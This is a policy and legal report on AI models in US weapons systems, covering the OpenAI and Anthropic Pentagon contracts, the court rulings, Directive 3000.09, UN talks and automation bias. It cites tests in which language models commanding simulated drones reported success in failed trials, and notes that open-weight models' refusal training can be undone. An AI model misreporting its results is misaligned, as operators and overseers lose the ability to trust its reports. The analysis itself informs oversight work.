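On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, hours after the Pentagon had moved against Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which includes some of the contract's wording and lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores for citizens.

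The contract is less absolute about weapons. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and forbids using it "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The word "independently" probably exempts a model from the ban if a person approves its decisions as it directs a weapon. The condition about human control gives the government even more discretion, because the government writes the policy that determines when the ban applies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon needed no human control after launch, the published clause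 would seem to let an OpenAI model direct it, despite the red line.

OpenAI says a later policy change would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for the requirement to test such systems, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when the weapons ban applies. Another part of the contract may settle this. In March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on domestic surveillance, but the published addition does not mention weapons.

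The company also relies on technical controls. It runs its own "safety stack", a set of programs that includes classifiers. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. It has promised not to supply models without safety training.

Classifiers are probably better at detecting a request to spy on Americans than at enforcing the weapons clause. Whether a model directs a weapon "independently" depends on whether a person approves its order, and that approval may happen in other software after the model has answered. If the model writes a task to strike a truck, one system might require an officer to review and approve it, while another sends it straight to the drone. The classifier could receive exactly the same text in both cases. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need the approval records or a trustworthy description of the whole system.

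OpenAI says its security-cleared engineers will work with the government and its cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It doesn't say that they will approve individual requests, which would be impractical anyway. But an engineer who helps to install the model might notice that someone has connected it to a strike system. How much staff notice depends on how many there are and which projects they can access, and OpenAI's statement covers neither.

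OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees that the press obtained and the district court describes. Amodei runs a competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business when he wrote the memo, but his criticism has some merit because a classifier can't detect everything the clause prohibits.

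### Does keeping the model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

OpenAI's agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, not on edge devices such as a computer aboard a drone. The company argues that this limit rules out fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment".

A weapon that must keep operating after it loses contact, such as a drone chasing a moving target through jamming, needs software on board. If that software can't be an OpenAI model, the company has excluded one important use.

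But a model can direct a weapon without being aboard it. The rifle in the video received commands from OpenAI's online service. Ravichandran and colleagues' wheeled robots also used an OpenAI model over a network.

A drone with its own autopilot needs even less contact. If a model in a data center picks a parked truck from the shared map and sends its position to an attack drone 10 kilometers away, the flight takes 4 minutes at 150 kilometers an hour. The model might take 3 seconds to write the order, and the network a moment to deliver it. After that, the drone would still attack the truck even if the enemy jammed the link for the rest of the flight or OpenAI switched off the model.

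Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's model from running aboard a drone, but the model can still choose the target. From a data center, it could order a drone to attack a truck, and a small onboard program, possibly from another company, could find the truck at the end of the flight. If no person approved the order, most people would call this an autonomous attack.

When a model runs in the cloud, its provider can see more of how it is used and can cut off access. Bloomberg Government says cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems, but are also easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. Cutting off the model would stop only later orders, so it matters much more in a campaign of a hundred attacks than in a single attack.

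The promise about edge devices covers only what OpenAI supplies under this agreement. The company has also released open-weight models that can run on such devices, and its partners in the Pentagon's drone contest may be using one of them.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic had stricter wording but weaker technical controls. Its military policy allowed uses that its ordinary policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon accepted these terms for a time. It cleared Anthropic for secret work and, in July 2025, gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

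The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Published drone tests support him, at least for the models of the time. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights, language models reported success in half of the trials they had failed. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

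Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

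The Pentagon offered a compromise that week that used some of Anthropic's wording. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic rejected it because the department could still have set the limits aside when it thought this necessary. Amodei said publicly that the company could not agree "in good conscience" and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about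 a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### The Pentagon's case

Trump and Hegseth appealed mainly to democracy. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress passes the laws the forces must follow, but nobody elected the executives of an AI company. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use takes a decision away from people whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but did not accept that this obliged it to supply its product for all of them.

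There is also a practical argument against company restrictions. Thayer, whose organization, the America First Policy Institute, sided with the Pentagon, points to the "operational uncertainty" created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work during the operation. Modern command systems also combine many companies' products. If each company set its own rules for military use, officers would have to follow all of them, even when they conflicted.

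Michael said that in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Such a call would not help a base with 48 seconds to stop a drone. But the instruction applied only to exceptions, and the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

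The democratic argument is convincing about who should decide how a country fights, but it is a weaker reason to punish a company that won't sell, because the government can buy from someone else. A manufacturer's limit can also reflect technical knowledge. If an aircraft maker says that a wing will fail above a certain load, few people would call this a veto over the air force. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly technical, although the company also said that dropping its restrictions would contradict its values.

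The word "lawful" also gives the executive branch more freedom than it might seem to. Congress has passed few specific rules on AI in weapons, so much of the limit on the Pentagon comes from its own policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite. A law from Congress would address the complaint about unelected executives and would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers.

### Two courts, two answers

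Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin soon suspended the measures before her. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The government later backed away from that claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin also noted that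 the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, a three-judge panel declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model, including Claude and the models that have replaced it.

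On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The second law defines the risk partly as the risk that someone might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its operation. The majority held that neither word requires a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court. CCIA warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology company that sells to the military.

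Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception, and objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for a company to have effective controls. OpenAI can block requests on a system it runs, which is much closer to what Michael feared in his memo than Anthropic's sole power, which was to hold the Pentagon to a contract. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's terms and has no apparent complaint about them. But if a classifier blocked an order that a commander considered lawful and urgent, OpenAI would have to weigh its red line against the risk of getting the same label as Anthropic.

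On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been made public by early December. For now, the designation under the second law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

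### What the other suppliers accepted

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10, Michael told reporters, and it expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven, the military's system for finding and choosing targets, had switched months earlier. Michael said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He also said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the reason for the dispute.

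Anthropic's refusal therefore stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for some purposes, but not from using other language models for them. Replacing Anthropic as a supplier took more than half a year. The Pentagon now has several models installed, so the next refusal should disrupt its work much less.

**Google and xAI** have disclosed much less about their terms than OpenAI has. In early 2026, the Pentagon and xAI agreed to run Grok on the Pentagon's classified cloud, and Google signed its deal for classified work in April. Hegseth's January order requires an "any lawful use" provision in contracts like these, so both companies have presumably accepted one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, though he was trying to win a negotiation at the time.

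An "any lawful use" provision can coexist with other limits, as it does in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, so Google and xAI may have a similar weapons clause. It is also unclear whether either company runs its own classifiers on the classified network.

### When no provider sees the use

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of these controls. Its license can forbid use in weapons, but the developer won't see when someone breaks the terms. Users can undo the model's training to refuse by training it further. The developer also has no user accounts to close and can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

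Claude Gov shows that a closed model can be almost as far out of its developer's reach.

| | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's 2026 agreement | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Depends on the license |
| Can the developer see requests? | No | Its classifiers can; what its staff can read is not public | No |
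| Can it block a request? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it withhold the next version? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not releasing it |

Control depends more on who runs the computer than on whether the model's weights are public. Anthropic still had two advantages over the developer of an open-weight model: it knew who its customer was, and the customer needed it for new versions. These advantages gave it influence in a negotiation but did not let it stop a particular order.

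The small offline models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested failed most of their missions, but a small model trained on drone data did best in Park and colleagues' real flights. A group with some engineering skill can therefore get useful results from a small model on a narrow enough job, such as translating a few dozen kinds of order.

Militaries also have reason to prefer models that run outside the provider's data center, because a drone fleet has to keep working when the enemy jams its links. A developer is likely to see less of how its model is used as the model moves closer to the fighting.

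When the model's developer can't refuse, other parties still can, including the administrator of the command software and the makers of the drone and the weapon. Their controls work the same way with any model. But in a military system, most of these parties work for the armed forces or sell to them, so they will usually apply the military's own limits.

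## What do military and international rules require before a weapon is released?

US policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate" human judgment, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials. A language model that only drafts strike orders for an operator would normally not need that approval. International law requires states to follow the laws of war, and it requires most states to check new weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A UN conference in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate one.

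### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version cited here, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is "on the loop", meaning able to override it.

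A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category, such as any tank of a particular model.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. The US government had defended the word in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The argument is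 fair, since a ship's missile defenses and a drone hunting trucks near a town need different rules. But leaving the word undefined also makes the standard hard to fail. Under the same sentence, one official could accept a commander's approval of a whole plan as appropriate, and another could insist on approval of each target.

A weapon must also complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A chat interface that accepted a strike order without making this division clear would not meet the requirement.

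### Who needs senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure if there is an urgent military need.

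Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for supervised defense apply only to "materiel" targets, which means equipment and not people. A counter-drone system could therefore choose and shoot down drones by itself, with an operator watching, without going to the three officials. That is understandable, since a base may have only seconds to respond. But the directive takes its definition of materiel from the Pentagon's dictionary, where the word covers military equipment in general. The directive does not require the equipment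 to be uncrewed, so a crewed aircraft could also count as materiel.

Exempt weapons still require testing and legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. How often the Pentagon has used the senior review is unknown. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

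### Three language-model interfaces

The directive does not mention language models. The table applies its text to three interfaces that differ in what the model may do.

| Interface | Likely category | Senior review? | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what the sensors detect | Outside the directive, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No | Whether the model is part of a "weapon system" |
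| Drafts a strike task and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | No, if there is no autonomous mode | Whether approving a target counts as selecting it |
| Replans an approved strike | Depends on what it may change | Yes, if it may choose a new target and no exemption applies | When a changed target is still the approved one |

The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover a model used only for reporting, such as one that summarizes video from camera drones at a headquarters. If engineers build the same model into a counter-drone system with a gun, the rules on design and testing would apply, because pointing out possible targets is one of the functions the directive lists for semi-autonomous weapons. The senior review would still not be required.

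Suppose a map shows three trucks. The model picks one and drafts a task to strike it, and an operator reads and approves the task. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which the model arguably did first. But the directive also allows software to suggest targets, so the operator's approval probably counts as the selection, provided the operator can refuse or pick another truck. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and doesn't require the operator to see a picture.

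The exemption also depends on whether the system has a mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously. According to Anduril's guides, a program can send Lattice a task without anyone pressing a button. The system needs senior review if an integrator intends to use that route for strikes the model has chosen, but it seems to remain exempt if the route merely exists. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the military already fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Such a weapon then stays in the semi-autonomous category because of an order or a software setting, which someone can change quickly.

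When a model replans a mission by changing the route, the timing or the drone, the target is still the one the operator chose. This is also true if the target is a truck that drives away and the drone follows it. But if the model sends the drone to a different truck that fits the same description, the model has selected a target.

Scout AI's demonstration is a difficult case because the commander approved the plan before the drones had found the truck. The directive counts missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics maximize the chance that only selected targets will be in the missile's view. One truck on an empty test range could meet that condition. On a busy road, "a blue truck east of the airfield" is closer to a type of target, and approving a type is not enough for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

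The demonstration would probably not have needed senior approval under any reading of the directive. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and formal development starts only after a preliminary design review or a similar milestone. Companies in the Pentagon's drone contest could likewise demonstrate a great deal before the three officials had to review it.

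### An overdue revision

The 2023 text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still applies.

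The memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the Pentagon that month, Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough to study the dangers to US troops. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations, and warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident. A host country might then restrict US use of its bases or airspace.

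In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued separate guidance to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Analysts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. CSIS wants the directive to state explicitly that software that commands weapons can itself be an autonomous weapon. It argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the decision to strike may come from the program that assigns targets to a hundred of them. The Just Security article proposes keeping the existing structure and tightening the terms.

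The CSIS proposal would settle the replanning case by classifying an orchestrator that can swap one truck for another without approval as an autonomous weapon, whatever it is connected to at the time. But the paper also suggests covering any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include a program that writes summaries. If the same three officials had to review every summary tool, they would have less time for the orchestrators. CSIS doesn't want its definition to slow the technology down, and it urges the military to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now because Russia is learning from systems it already uses in Ukraine.

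Congress has mostly required notice and reports from the Pentagon. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Neither act bans these weapons or makes the senior review a legal requirement, so a defense secretary can still change the review. In 2026, a Senate panel went further and approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president.

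### Testing a model that keeps changing

The U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and check that the weapon resists jamming, deception and cyberattack. Published tests of language models that command drones have included very little of this.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and explains that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. The officials who approve the weapon therefore decide what counts as acceptable.

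After the first operational tests, further changes require new tests to confirm that safety features still work. Testers may have to test the whole system again if its "state transition matrix" changes. This matrix charts how the system can move from one operating state to another, for example from searching to tracking. The rule suits conventional software, whose states engineers can list, but no such list exists for a language model. A new version of the model can interpret an old order differently even if the matrix stays the same.

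An integrator can limit the problem by tracking the state of each strike task in ordinary software, outside the language model. A task might be drafted, approved, sent or canceled, and it would move from drafted to approved only with a person's consent. Engineers could test that rule thoroughly and keep it when they replace the model. They would still have to test the new model's drafts, because the rule can't detect a draft that names the wrong truck. With each new version, they would also have to restart the long run of successes needed to show a low error rate.

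Before fielding, the officials must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A programmer can fix a wrong altitude limit by changing one line of code. If a language model omits conditions such as "once the ambulance has left", engineers might give it new instructions or train it further, and either could affect how it handles other orders.

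### Does adding a language model make a weapon new?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews. In its 2006 guide to such reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advises states to also review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function.

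Whether a language model alters a weapon's function depends on what the model replaces. If a crew used to pick a target from a menu and now speaks its number, the missile works as before. An earlier review of the warhead still holds, and the lawyers mainly need to know how often the software gets the number wrong. If the model now identifies which truck the crew means, it affects who gets hit, and that matters legally because an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians. This change looks like a new means or method of warfare even if the missile is unchanged.

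US policy is more explicit than the treaty. The directive requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so connecting a model to an approved weapon should normally require one. It does not specify how large a software change must be to require a new review. Correcting a typo clearly should not, but replacing the whole model seems large enough, because the lawyers' conclusions depend on test results from the old model.

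Senior review has a higher threshold. An approved autonomous weapon goes back to the three officials only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An integrator who considers two models interchangeable might conclude that replacing one with the other is not a substantial change.

Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their weapons reviews, and outsiders can rarely tell how thorough those reviews were. A review covers the weapon's expected use, so it can't establish whether a particular future attack will be lawful.

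### Rules of engagement

The people who order and carry out the attack are responsible for that judgment. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They apply in addition to the laws of war and can be stricter. For example, a commander might permit attacks on launch crews but require a colonel's approval for any attack within 500 meters of a hospital.

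Ordinary software can enforce part of this rule by measuring the distance to the hospital, holding the task and checking that the approving account belongs to a colonel. Other rules depend on judgment. For example, US forces may defend themselves against "hostile intent", which no sensor measures. A language model could use the rule to assess whether a truck approaching a base shows hostile intent, but the directive makes the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon responsible for following the rules of engagement.

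The duty to take care continues after approval. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Someone must therefore be able to notice this, and the weapon must be able to stop. In Anduril's published design, a drone's software can reject a request to cancel a task. If that task is a strike, any refusal would have to comply with Article 57.

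### The UN talks

For more than ten years, states have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023, its members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the result would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

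Much of the argument was about how to describe the human role. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, in early 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow meaningful human control, and others complained that the draft no longer included earlier wording on predictability and reliability. The group's chair told delegates at a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report on September 4.

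The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement.

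The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate lets governments work on text, but if they still need consensus in 2028, the states that blocked a treaty this time can block one again.

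Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. There appear to be enough of them to do so. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, counts 98, although JURIST describes these as states "supporting or open to" negotiations. The United States and Russia never joined the mine or cluster munition bans, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the main developers.

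A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover most of the interfaces that companies have shown. The UN describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A model that drafts strikes for an operator to approve falls outside that description, even if the operator barely reviews them. Wording such as "meaningful human control" could cover such a model if the drafters specify what an operator must know before approving an attack.

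### What is a person's approval worth?

Experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine that is wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), briefly showed volunteers a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteers had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

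The volunteers couldn't look again, so it was reasonable to defer to an adviser they believed had some skill. An operator with live video can check, but people with good instruments also miss things when they have an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

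Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off at higher levels of knowledge. A one-hour briefing on a new interface could therefore conceivably make operators less careful.

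None of these samples consisted of soldiers, who have training and answer for their mistakes. But training and accountability did not prevent US Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq from shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software.

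The timing of an approval also affects which errors it can prevent. Suppose a commander approves a plan to strike ten vehicles, and the drones' software matches the wrong vehicle to its description 5% of the time. This gives an average of 0.5 wrong targets per plan (10 × 0.05), and if the errors are independent, about 40% of plans will include at least one (1 − 0.95^10). The commander can't prevent these errors because the matching happens after the approval. If an operator sees each vehicle before the strike and catches four out of five wrong matches, the average falls to 0.1 per plan. If the operator is tired and catches only one in five, the average falls only to 0.4, although the record will show ten separate human approvals.

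A commander approving the whole plan usually has more time and can check things that a picture of one truck doesn't show, such as whether the ten strikes together would block the road to a hospital. A planned attack on parked vehicles usually leaves time to approve both the plan and each strike, but if both approvals are required, jamming could stop some lawful attacks.

People also make fatal targeting mistakes without AI. In 2015, the crew of a US gunship over Kunduz, Afghanistan, was looking for a building that insurgents had seized. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched the description they had heard. They chose a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew didn't have the list aboard. A program with no language model could have warned them by comparing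 the building's position with the list.

In the similar Vincennes disaster of 1988, the cruiser's computers correctly recorded that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending toward the ship. A clear spoken report of the recorded altitude might have prevented the attack, and a language model could give one. Deferring to a machine is also the right choice when the machine is more accurate. A person who is correct 70% of the time when working alone makes fewer mistakes by always following an adviser that is correct 90% of the time.

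Requiring an operator's approval adds no protection if the operator approves everything, including the model's errors. It protects people when the operator can see something the model can't, or checks the same thing in a different way. Testers could measure this before fielding by giving the same cases to the model alone, to soldiers alone and to soldiers using the model. The test would need to include enough wrong suggestions to measure how often soldiers reject them.
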